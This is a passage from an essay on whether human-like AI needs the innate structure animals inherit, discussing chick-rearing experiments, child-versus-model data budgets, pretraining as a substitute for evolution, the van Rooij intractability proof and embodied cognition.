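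They explain the pattern by what each subsystem does. A general learning algorithm can use more copies of the same unit, much as a larger artificial network can use more parameters. An innate behaviour needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for example, requires the brainstem to activate dozens of muscles in sequence while keeping food out of the airway, and that circuit is no use for controlling thirst. On this account, the human cortex could grow quickly after the split from chimpanzees because it needed more copies of the same unit and few new designs.

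We would expect this if Byrnes were right, but it isn't an independent test. Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and thank him for help with the writing. The main atlases were also public when they proposed their explanation. A stronger test would use the theory to predict something about cells that nobody has examined yet.

The atlases also don't show whether the cortex learns from scratch. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, think it contains specialised inborn modules, and they can reply that cell types are the wrong thing to count. Two computer chips can contain the same few kinds of transistor and do different jobs. Shuvaev and colleagues used a small artificial genome to generate networks whose units were all of one kind, and the networks' inherited skill was all in the connections. An atlas of adult cells could also miss molecular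 markers that guided the wiring only while the brain was growing.

Critics can also point to visible differences within the cortex. Some parts have three layers of cells and others six or more, neuron shapes vary, and each area has its own long-range connections. One well-known map distinguishes 180 areas. Byrnes regards these as different settings of one algorithm. He notes that three-layered cortex changes gradually into six-layered cortex, which would be odd if the two ran unrelated algorithms. This supports a common design, but areas that share a design could still inherit different connections. The claim that the cortex is uniform is therefore better supported than the claim that it is useless at birth.

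### Raising chicks and networks on the same images

A direct way to test whether an ability requires inborn knowledge is to give an animal and an artificial network the same experience and compare what they learn. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) does this with an older experiment in which chicks grew up seeing a single object. In the first week, the object turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second, the chicks had to choose between that object and an unfamiliar one, shown from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new, and they recognised their own object from all 12. Justin Wood, who ran the experiment, had concluded that the newborn brain has inherent machinery for recognising objects from any angle.

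To repeat this with networks, the team built a copy of the chicks' chamber in a video game engine. They moved a virtual camera through it to collect 80,000 images for each of the four conditions in which chicks had grown up, then used the images to train *transformers*, the kind of network on which language models are based. A transformer for vision cuts each image into patches and learns which patches are relevant to one another. It has no built-in knowledge of objects or space. The training used no labels, and taught the network to represent images from the same 300 milliseconds as similar and other images as different. Most of the transformers did at least as well as the chicks.

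A larger study, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024), measured how much of object recognition came from learning and how much from built-in structure. It used convolutional networks, whose wiring is modelled on the visual cortex and is built to treat nearby parts of an image as belonging together. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

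| Convolutional network | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The 4-layer network learned from the order of the images, and the other two learned from altered copies of single images. Nearly all of the 34-layer network's ability came from its built-in structure, even with random connection strengths, while nearly all of the 4-layer network's ability came from learning. Inborn structure and experience can therefore substitute for each other, at least on this task, and we can't tell from the final score which one a system relied on.

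The chicks and the networks that learned from the order of the images also tended to do worse on the same viewpoints. Pandey, Wood and their colleagues withdrew Wood's original conclusion and now think that newborns need only a general ability to learn from how images change over time. Another rearing study, *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* (2024), also suggests that chicks have to learn to recognise objects. The chicks recognised virtual objects that had surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. An inborn shape detector should presumably have recognised the drawings too.

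The comparison has several weaknesses. To score a network, the team added a simple classifier and trained it on labelled images of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 viewpoints, whereas the chicks had seen one object from one viewpoint. The networks still did better than chance when the classifier was trained on only one viewpoint, and four of five networks could tell the objects apart in a version with no labels. The similar errors may be weak evidence, because some views of an object are hard for any system to recognise.

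The claim that transformers are no more "data hungry" than chicks also depends on whether one counts different images or total presentations. The researchers estimate that a chick takes in about 3 million images in its first week, assuming it sees ten a second and sleeps half the time. The transformers were trained on only 80,000 different images, but 100 times each, which makes 8 million presentations.

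The experiments show that a general learner can acquire this ability from what a chick sees, but not that chicks acquire it that way. They do refute Wood's original argument that a chick's experience was too poor to explain its success.

In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on up to 160,000 simulated images of retinal waves, the activity that sweeps across the retina before birth. Newborn visual systems have early stages that respond to edges, later stages that respond to shapes, and neurons that cover a larger part of the scene at each stage. The untrained transformers had none of these features, and the trained ones developed all three. None appeared when the team scrambled the order of the images, so the smooth movement of the waves was essential.

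The study casts doubt on the idea that anything present at birth cannot have been learned. It provides less evidence about the role of genes. Pandey and colleagues wanted to know whether the structure could arise "without genes to instruct development in any way", but they based their simulator's settings on recordings from real chicks, whose genes presumably help shape their retinal waves. Evolution may have supplied both the learning system and the activity it first learns from. A few genes that shape the waves could replace many that would otherwise have to specify connections, which would help a small genome produce a large and orderly visual system.

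Object permanence may be harder to explain by general learning. A network that simply adapted to its experience should learn after thousands of examples that hidden objects change places, but the chicks didn't. None of these studies trained a network in the world where objects teleport. A network that was trained first on retinal waves, and then learned more slowly, might also fail to learn that hidden objects move. Testing this would help show whether Spelke's core knowledge of objects requires anything more than early training followed by slower learning.

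### What a builder would have to copy

Zador thinks a builder has to copy the rules that wire up an animal's brain, because these contain most of what the animal can do and make the rest quick to learn. He says engineers have already copied one principle from the visual cortex in convolutional networks, and he expects there to be more such principles. The transformer results weaken the argument that machines need them. Convolutional networks still scored higher than transformers in the same chamber, by about 7 percentage points in the closest comparison, so the built-in structure helped but was not necessary.

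If Spelke is right, the builder has to supply a few basic concepts, such as objects that persist and agents that act on them. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding in AI Models* (2025) similarly proposes that machines learn simple concepts first and build on them, as infants do, whereas engineers usually train a model on everything at once. The builder might need to supply even less. A model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published in 2012 has only two inborn parts, a detector for faces and a detector for one thing making another move. Things that move other things are usually hands, so the model learns to recognise hands. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so it then learns to tell where a person is looking.

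Wood's group would have the builder supply even less knowledge, giving the machine only a general learning system and the right experiences in the right order. They suggest starting machines with a "prenatal" stage like the one in their latest experiment. This would take few resources to try, but so far they have tested the idea only on vision.

Under Byrnes's theory, a builder would have two tasks. The first is to work out the brain's learning algorithms, which he expects to be fairly simple because they have to work for subjects as different as hunting and quantum mechanics. The builder could also leave some parts out, since some people live independently and hold down jobs without a cerebellum. The second task is to reproduce the steering subsystem. If Chen and Macosko are right about the cell types, that means working out hundreds of separate circuits with few principles in common. The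 steering subsystem is less than a tenth of the brain, but it would probably take most of the work for anyone who wants a faithful copy of what is inborn.

Much of that work would be wasted on a machine that doesn't need to swallow, get thirsty or find a mate. Byrnes thinks that a general intelligence would need some drives, such as curiosity, to start learning, but could do without human social instincts. Those instincts matter more to people concerned with what goals a machine will have. Chen and Macosko point out that developers adjust a language model's behaviour only after training it, using a reward based on people's judgements of its answers. They suggest that it is hard to make machines do what their makers intend partly because this reward is much simpler than an animal's many competing drives.

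Their own examples show that even a rich set of inborn drives can fail when the world changes. People have the full set and still eat far more sugar than is good for them, and caribou still migrate by the length of the day although the plants they eat now grow at a different time. Copying our drives would therefore not guarantee good behaviour in a machine whose circumstances are unlike those in which the drives evolved.

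## Whether training on human records can replace the inheritance

The builders of today's language models started with random numbers and trained the models on human writing, without copying an animal's drives, reflexes or wiring rules. The models' success may mean that the inheritance matters less than Zador thinks, or that the models picked up a substitute for it from the text.

### Two loops, one inside the other

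Zador describes an animal's abilities as the product of two nested processes. The inner loop is learning, which changes the connections in one brain during one lifetime. The outer loop is evolution, which changes the genes that wire the brain. The AI researcher Quintin Pope goes through one turn of the outer loop in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023):

1. A generation is born.
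2. Its members learn throughout their lives, taking many billions of small steps between them.
3. They die, and everything they learned is lost.
4. Some left more young than others, so the mix of genes in the next generation is slightly different.

The learning in step 2 still affects the outer loop, because animals that quickly learn something useful tend to have more offspring. Over many generations, evolution can favour brains whose inductive biases suit what their species needs to learn.

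A network that starts from random numbers has no ancestors, so its training has to do the work of both loops.

Engineers do run an outer loop of their own when they try out designs and keep the ones that work. In Patel's *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Sutton even says that when a network applies its learning well to new situations, it is because researchers kept adjusting the design until it did. But this loop is tiny compared with evolution's. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computation tuning GPT-4's design as it did on the final training run.

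### A child's data and a model's

People often say that a child needs far less data than a model. Zador gives the example of a system trained on more than 10 million question-answer pairs to answer questions about pictures. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to collect that many answers.

The gap is much wider for language. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. At the higher rate, a 13-year-old has heard:

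7 million words × 13 years = 91 million words

Developers of the leading models seldom publish how much text they train them on, but some makers of downloadable models do. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 (2025) on 36 trillion. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so the totals are roughly 11 trillion and 27 trillion words, or 120,000 and 300,000 times as many as the child has heard.

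Children also learn from what they see. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes = 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which at about four bytes each is 6 × 10¹³ bytes, half as much data as reaches a child's eyes. But most of what the eye receives repeats what was there a moment earlier, so there is less to learn from it than the byte count suggests. Sight can't be the main reason children can learn language from so few words, because children who are blind from birth learn to speak fluently too.

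If evolution counts as part of the child's data, one way to include it is to add the size of the genome. Plain English text takes about six bytes per word, so the genome's 750 megabytes is as much data as 125 million words. Adding it more than doubles the child's total, but Llama 3's training data is still about 50,000 times as large.

Another way is to count all the experience that went into selecting the genome. Zador says evolution drew on the lives of "quadrillions of individuals". If there were only one quadrillion (10¹⁵), and each lived just one day, their lives would add up to almost 10²⁰ seconds. Even if each second counts as only one token, the child's side has about six million times as much data as Llama 3.

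| What counts as the child's data | Which has more, the child or Llama 3? |
|---|---|
| Words heard by age 13 | Llama 3, by about 120,000 times |
| Those words plus the genome, measured as text | Llama 3, by about 50,000 times |
| Everything seen by age 4, in bytes | The child, by about 2 times |
| The lives of the child's ancestors, at one token a second | The child, by about 6 million times |

The genome's size understates what evolution contributed, because a byte that has survived millions of years of selection is presumably more useful than a byte of ordinary conversation. Counting everything that happened in our ancestors' lives overstates it, because natural selection used very little of that. So nobody can say how much data a child uses in total. Children do need less data after birth than a machine needs in training, but they start with what they inherited, whereas the machine had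 to build its own starting point.

### Ghosts and squirrels

Karpathy thinks pretraining, which he calls "our crappy evolution", can build that starting point. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he points out that a newborn zebra that moved its muscles at random until something worked "wouldn't get very far at all". A network with billions of random parameters has the same problem, and engineers are not going to rerun evolution to solve it. But they have an enormous number of documents, and imitating these gets the network to a point where it can start to learn from trial and error.

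He calls the result a ghost, meaning an imperfect replica of people distilled from what they wrote. He thinks further training may make ghosts more like animals, or that they may always differ from animals and still be extremely useful, as aeroplanes are despite differing from birds.

In his interview with Karpathy, *AGI is still a decade away*, Patel objects to the analogy. He argues that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge, so evolution seems to have given us an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining fills a network with the knowledge itself. Karpathy accepts much of this but says that pretraining does two separate things, storing facts and forming circuits that can learn. A language model given a few worked examples of a new task in its prompt can often do the task without any change to its parameters, an ability called *in-context learning*. Karpathy recalls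 an experiment in which researchers set a network's parameters by hand so that it used gradient descent to fit a straight line to points in its prompt. He suspects that ordinary models do something similar.

On this view, pretraining is a language model's outer loop and in-context learning is its inner loop. The fairest comparison with a child learning something new may therefore be a trained model learning from its prompt.

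Patel adds that a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each token of its training, but uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its prompt, about 35 million times as much. This ratio compares memory use per token and doesn't measure how much the model learns, since 17 bits are enough to identify any one of its roughly 128,000 possible tokens.

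Karpathy even thinks models store too many facts. He would like to remove most of them and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and solve problems. *AGI is still a decade away*, Willison's (2025) blog post about the interview, quotes Karpathy's complaint that coding agents kept misunderstanding one of his programs because they had memorized the usual ways of writing such code. Coding agents have improved a lot since then. If someone extracted such a core and it was small, it would resemble what Patel thinks the genome carries. But a model may need many of its facts to reason, and nobody knows how far the facts and the reasoning can be separated.

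Sutton thinks imitation is the wrong place to start. He argues that nothing in nature learns from examples of the right action. Babies wave their hands and move their eyes, and nobody shows them which muscles to use. They have goals, so they can tell from the consequences whether an action was good. In his view, a model that learns to predict text can't do this, because it never finds out whether what it said was right.

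He told Patel that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it, and that methods that learn from experience then overtake theirs. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the board game Go partly from human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and was stronger.

Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals don't learn by having someone else control their movements. But he doubts that the two usual examples, Go and animals, show that a machine could learn everything from experience, because Go is a closed world with simple rules and an animal such as a squirrel doesn't start from nothing.

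The second objection is strong. Sutton can correctly answer that evolution worked by trial and error, so no squirrel or ancestor of a squirrel ever learned by imitating a document. But an engineer who starts without human records then has to find another source for what the squirrel inherits, and estimates of the computation evolution used suggest that repeating its search would be infeasible.

Sutton does see one way machines could improve on animals. Every child has to learn about the world again, whereas one trained machine could be copied to give the next its starting point. He expects this to save far more effort than learning from people would. The new machine would inherit everything its predecessor had learned, with no genomic bottleneck. His view of language models also seems to have softened a little. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports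 that he thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and that he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

### Culture as a second inheritance

People already have a way around the loss of learning at death, because they teach one another. In Pope's account, this gives humans a second channel of inheritance beside the genes. He estimates how much faster it is:

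- A brain makes two updates a second, which is about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years.
- Evolution makes one update per generation.
- If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

The estimate assumes that one change in a brain is worth as much as one generation of natural selection, and Pope chose the figure of one part in 10,000 for illustration. Still, recent history supports his conclusion that culture is far faster than natural selection. People have gone from stone tools to computers with very little change in their genes.

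Pope argues against the idea that AI will suddenly become far more capable because early humans did. He thinks human abilities took off when learning began to accumulate, and that their breadth did not come from a small change to the brain. In his view, AI developers have no similar takeoff ahead of them, because they already put most of their computation into the learning itself.

His argument also helps explain why pretraining works so well. Writing is the best record of the second channel, and a language model is trained on an enormous amount of it. If culture accounts for most of the difference between modern people and their ancestors of 100,000 years ago, a machine trained on that record doesn't need to get the difference from genes.

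A machine trained on human records may still need something in place of the genes that let people absorb a culture. Around 1950, the psychologists Keith and Cathy Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child, and she learned to say only about four words. A chimpanzee's vocal tract is poorly suited to speech, but even chimpanzees that were taught signs did not acquire anything like a full human language. They had access to human culture but lacked the inherited ability to take in most of it. Transformers can take in a great deal of it, although nobody designed them to resemble the parts of the human brain that handle language.

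Sutton gives culture a much smaller role. Patel put to him the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders and make small improvements. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of" learning by trial and error and by prediction, which people share with other animals. He may well be right about a machine meant to move like a squirrel, but most of what a machine has to learn to do mathematics comes from culture.

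### Skills that evolution did not prepare us for

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks that pretraining is meant to fill the role of both evolution and childhood, but that something is missing. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and says that a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

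People may learn quickly because evolution gave them a head start. Sutskever accepts this explanation for sight, hearing and movement, since our ancestors needed good eyes and good balance for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but could already recognise cars at five. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them specifically. He concludes that if people learn them quickly and reliably, they probably "just have better machine learning, period".

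His argument counts against the idea that inherited knowledge of particular subjects explains everything, but it doesn't rule out other inherited explanations. If people have a better learning algorithm than a transformer does, the genome is the obvious source. General biases, such as a preference for simple rules or curiosity when something doesn't fit, could have helped our ancestors track animals and could now help us learn algebra.

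The genomic bottleneck should favour biases of this kind, since general rules take up less room than specific ones. Zador points out that the visual and auditory cortices have quite similar wiring, although they deal with very different signals.

People may also do well at mathematics because they reuse older abilities, such as judging quantities and finding their way around. The people who invented mathematics and programming languages chose notations that others could learn. A subject taught for centuries may fit the human mind because people have shaped it to do so.

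Sutskever's claim that models are worse than people at learning also needs better evidence. He relies on anecdotes, and most people take years of lessons to learn a fairly small amount of mathematics. By the end of 2026, models were far better at mathematics than nearly all people, but this does not refute him, because he had already granted in the interview that they were better than the average person at mathematics and coding. Testing his claim would require people and models to learn the same unfamiliar subject from the same material.

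If Sutskever is right, copying the brain's learning method would be easier than Zador's examples suggest, because an engineer would need to copy one general principle rather than a long list of inborn skills. Sutskever says he has ideas about the principle but can't discuss them freely. He also allows that human neurons may do more computing than people assume, which would make the method harder to copy.

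Sutskever is less sure that machines can do without our emotions. He describes a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever infers that evolution may have built in something like a *value function*, which in reinforcement learning is an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong. Sutskever thinks a model might get a value function from pretraining, since people write a great deal about what they want and regret, but he isn't certain. Under Byrnes's theory, the original signals would come from the steering subsystem, and writing would contain only their effects.

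### Learning from a child's share of data

Researchers can test how much a network needs a head start by giving it only as much data as a child gets. The BabyLM competition has done this for language since 2023. Contestants train a model on at most 100 million words in the main track, or 10 million in a smaller one. Much of the text is transcribed speech, including speech to children. The tests include choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs that differ by a word or two, and answering questions about the meaning of short passages.

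*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reported that the best entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. The winners had mostly improved the design of the network. Many teams instead tried to imitate childhood by giving the model easy text first and harder text later, but this rarely helped much.

A network with no inborn knowledge of grammar can learn a good deal of it from about as many words as a child hears. This weakens the argument that children must be born knowing grammar because they hear too little to learn it. The tests cover only a small part of what a person knows, so they give little evidence about whether such a network could learn the rest.

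The small models' training also involved far more repetition than a child gets. A child usually hears a sentence once, whereas some contestants trained their models on the same text hundreds of times. In the second round, in 2024, entries that used more computation in training tended to score higher, and for 2025 the organisers limited contestants to ten passes through the data. More training on the same text can evidently make up for some of the missing words. The 2024 round also had a track for models that learn from pictures and text together, somewhat as children do, but no entry beat the organisers' own baseline models.

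Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking life in that period, yielded 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

Their network had one part for images and another for words. Training pushed the two parts to give similar outputs for a frame and an utterance from the same moment, and different outputs when the two came from different moments. The team tested the network with a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the child's recordings. It chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With pictures of objects on a plain white background, which looked quite different from the recordings, its score fell to about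 35%.

This shows that a fairly general learner can connect common words to things from a small sample of what one child saw and heard. The learner had some help that a baby lacks, because people had already transcribed the speech into separate written words, but it could not move, point or ask questions.

The recordings may also have reflected some of the child's inheritance. The child chose where to turn the camera, presumably guided in part by inborn interests in faces, hands and moving things. Text is similar, since people write about what matters to them. A network that learns from human records can therefore benefit from human drives without having any of its own.

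### A proof that learning cannot work

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that engineers cannot produce human-like AI by training it on human behaviour, however much their methods improve. They present a mathematical proof that the task is *intractable*, meaning that the resources it requires grow too fast with the size of the problem for anyone ever to supply them.

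They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them, without errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance:

probability of a human-like response ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

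Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |Bₛ| is the number that a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice would be human-like 5% of the time. The margin above chance, ε(n), may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. With a margin of 1/n² and descriptions 1,000 bits long, a score of 5.0001% would be enough. Dr. Ingenia also does not have to succeed every time.

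The proof shows that if she had a fast method, it would also solve a puzzle that is known to be intractable. The puzzle supplies examples of inputs, each with an answer of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. The argument then goes as follows:

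1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Give it the puzzle's examples, treating the inputs as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples, and repeat the whole process several times.
4. If the best program beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If none does, there is no such program.
5. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara has shown to be intractable, so the fast method cannot exist.

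Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like until somebody tests it carefully.

Brains show that human-like behaviour can be produced, and the proof by van Rooij and colleagues allows for this. They assume that human thought is a kind of computation, that a program for it exists, and even that the program may run quickly. They claim only that nobody can find this program in a reasonable time by learning from examples of behaviour. Evolution is not a clear counterexample, because it never had to match a target that somebody had set in advance.

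Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a more serious problem in the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the puzzle's examples, which can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those examples. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

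Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would prove that a network cannot learn to classify ordinary photographs, which networks have done well since 2012. It would even prove that a machine cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. For example, the moves in human chess games nearly always follow the rules.

Somebody might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any procedure, including encrypting a message with a secret key, which no learner could predict from the results. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such procedures, and that a learner that saw the intermediate steps would have a much easier task. If the data left out the key, no learner could succeed, but we would learn nothing interesting about human thought from that.

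These objections are convincing. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) also treats the proof as flawed. Language models are practical evidence against the proof's conclusion. A model that chooses among 100,000 possible tokens and often predicts what a person wrote next does thousands of times better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem is about how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success at one level of complexity doesn't contradict it. But then the theorem doesn't establish the level at which learning has to fail, and that level may be far above the complexity of any situation people face.

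Guerzhoy says he has not proved that learning human-like behaviour is tractable. It could still be intractable for some reason that nobody has identified. He thinks any successful proof of intractability would have to account for inductive biases, because a learner with the right ones can succeed where a blind search would fail. Children are the best evidence that such biases exist. They learn to behave like people from fewer than 100 million words and a few years of experience, with whatever help they get from less than a gigabyte of DNA. But they gather much of that experience by moving around and handling things, which a language model does not do when it learns from text.

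## Whether a body is part of what must be copied

A language model has no hands, muscles or stomach, and some researchers think this limits how intelligent it can become. They make three claims that are easy to confuse:

- The body does some of the thinking.
- A mind can be learned only through a body.
- Physical skill is part of the intelligence that a machine has to match.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, someone might believe that learning to think requires eyes and hands, but that a mind that had already learned could continue inside a computer.

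### Thinking with the world

The claim that the body does some of the thinking comes from *embodied cognition*, a research programme in philosophy, psychology and robotics. Its supporters reject the idea that the mind is a program running in the brain while the body only supplies inputs and carries out commands.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots based on this objection. Shakey, an earlier robot from the late 1960s, photographed a room, made a symbolic description of it and worked out a plan before moving. Some tasks took it days. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots that moved around ordinary offices without supervision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, one of them, Allen, had sensors connected directly to three behaviours: avoiding obstacles, wandering and heading for a target. Avoidance overrode the other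 two whenever something was in the way. Allen needed no internal model of the room because it could sense the room itself at any moment. Roomba vacuum cleaners later used similar ideas.

This approach is less promising for thinking about absent things. An animal that knows the way from A to B and from A to C, and then works out how to get from B to C, seems to need some kind of map. People can also think about things that don't exist, such as unicorns, which they can't do by checking the world.

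The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that the mind can extend beyond the body as well. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's who relies on a notebook for addresses as other people rely on memory, and argued that the notebook is part of his mind. Critics answer that it is only a tool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the dispute to the difference between the baking powder in a scone and the hot oven, which both make the scone rise, though only the baking powder is part of it.

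Engineers don't need to settle this. The argument for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind is that it does the same job as a memory in the head. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro points out that in an argument of this kind, the material doesn't matter as long as the job gets done. A machine would need something to do what the body does for thinking, but that could be software.

James Watt's governor, a favourite example in this literature, supports the same conclusion. It keeps a steam engine at a steady speed with two spinning balls that rise as the engine speeds up, closing the steam valve. Some philosophers think that minds work like this, through continuous physical interaction and without calculation. But an electronic controller can keep an engine just as steady by measuring its speed, comparing it with the target and correcting the difference. So even if the body does some of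 a person's thinking, a machine could match the result without a body.

### Moravec's paradox

The claim that a mind can be learned only through a body is a bigger problem for language models. One argument for it begins with *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that computers were good at many things that adults find hard, such as board games, and bad at things that small children do easily, such as recognising objects and picking them up.

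Zador quotes Moravec's explanation that evolution has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". Moravec argued that reasoning seems difficult only because we are not yet good at it. He called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because the much older knowledge in our senses and muscles supports it.

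According to the passage, perception and movement are harder to build than reasoning, and reasoning can't work without them. If both claims are true, engineers have to solve the harder problem before they can make any progress on reasoning. If only the first is true, they can build a machine that reasons without perception or movement.

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola and 25 colleagues, including LeCun and Marblestone, expected most of the work of building general AI to lie in matching the perception and movement of animals. They also thought that the language models of 2022 struggled with cause and effect because the models had no experience of the real world.

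The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson give a reason thought might depend on the body. People understand new ideas by comparing them with familiar ones, as when a parent tells a child that an election is a kind of race. The comparisons have to end somewhere, and Lakoff and Johnson think they end in ideas such as "up", which we get from having bodies that stand upright. They suggest that a spherical creature could not form some of our concepts.

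Psychologists have found links between concepts and movement. Tucker and Ellis showed people pictures of objects such as pans and asked whether each was the right way up. People answered faster when the handle pointed towards the hand they had to answer with, even though its direction was irrelevant to the question. Reading the word "kick" also activates brain areas that control kicking. Mahon and Caramazza reply that a person may understand the word first, and the activity may then spread to the motor areas because kicking and legs are associated. Even if the motor areas are part of how people understand "kick", the experiments don't show that understanding the word requires them.

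### Theorems proved without a body

Mathematics is a good test of the dependence claim because a proof is either valid or not, however fluently it is written. Conversation is a less reliable test because, as Zador and colleagues warned, fluency can trick people into thinking a machine is intelligent.

AI systems without bodies proved several major open conjectures in 2026, including, in November, the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture, which dates from 1859, describes where a certain function can equal zero and has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. These proofs suggest that abstract reasoning does not depend on the reasoner having its own senses and muscles.

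A defender of dependence can reply that the systems got the support indirectly, by learning from text written by people with bodies. That text is full of ideas that may have come from moving around, such as numbers arranged along a line. In a related distinction, Lloyd and Reilly say that artificial intelligence is founded on human language, while natural intelligence is founded on "the language of nature", meaning the laws of physics, chemistry and biology.

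The reply may be right about where mathematical ideas came from, but it replaces the claim that a mind needs a body with the much weaker claim that it needs either a body or a good record of what others learned with theirs. Engineers have that record. People use it too. For example, someone blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is more like red than like blue.

The reply also doesn't cover AlphaZero, which learned Go without any human games. But success in such a small, closed world doesn't show that a machine could invent mathematics without human help. Stronger evidence would be a system that started with only axioms and rules of inference and discovered deep theorems.

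Some people have had to learn with much less sensation or movement than others. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox as a baby and became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through words spelled into her hand and later earned a university degree. Children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles from infancy, typically never walk unaided if untreated, but their intelligence is generally normal.

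These cases count against any theory that a mind needs sight, hearing or the ability to walk. They can't show that a mind needs no body at all, because all these people could feel, taste and move to some extent, and they had inherited brains that evolved in bodies. The mathematical systems are better evidence on that point, and they make it very hard to defend the claim that abstract reasoning depends on a body. It is less clear whether a machine could learn everything else people know without one.

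### A Turing test for beavers

The remaining claim is that physical skill is itself part of intelligence. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Zador and colleagues object that this test leaves out the abilities people share with other animals. They propose an *embodied Turing test*, which an artificial animal passes if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from a real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees.

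The artificial animal can be a robot or a simulation. Zador and colleagues suggest starting with worms and flies and going on to fish, rodents and primates, using detailed recordings of how each animal behaves. They expect a system that could reproduce one species to be fairly easy to adapt to others, possibly even to humans.

This claim is a decision about what to count, so no argument about how minds work can refute it. The decision is reasonable for anyone who wants a machine that can do what people do, since cooks, nurses and plumbers use their intelligence through their hands. A machine that could prove theorems but couldn't lay a table would not match everything people can do.

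### What robots could do in 2026

Robots with impressive bodies are no longer rare. At a competition in Beijing in 2026, the humanoid robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. But according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), no robot could yet reliably do every step of the laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing the clothes.

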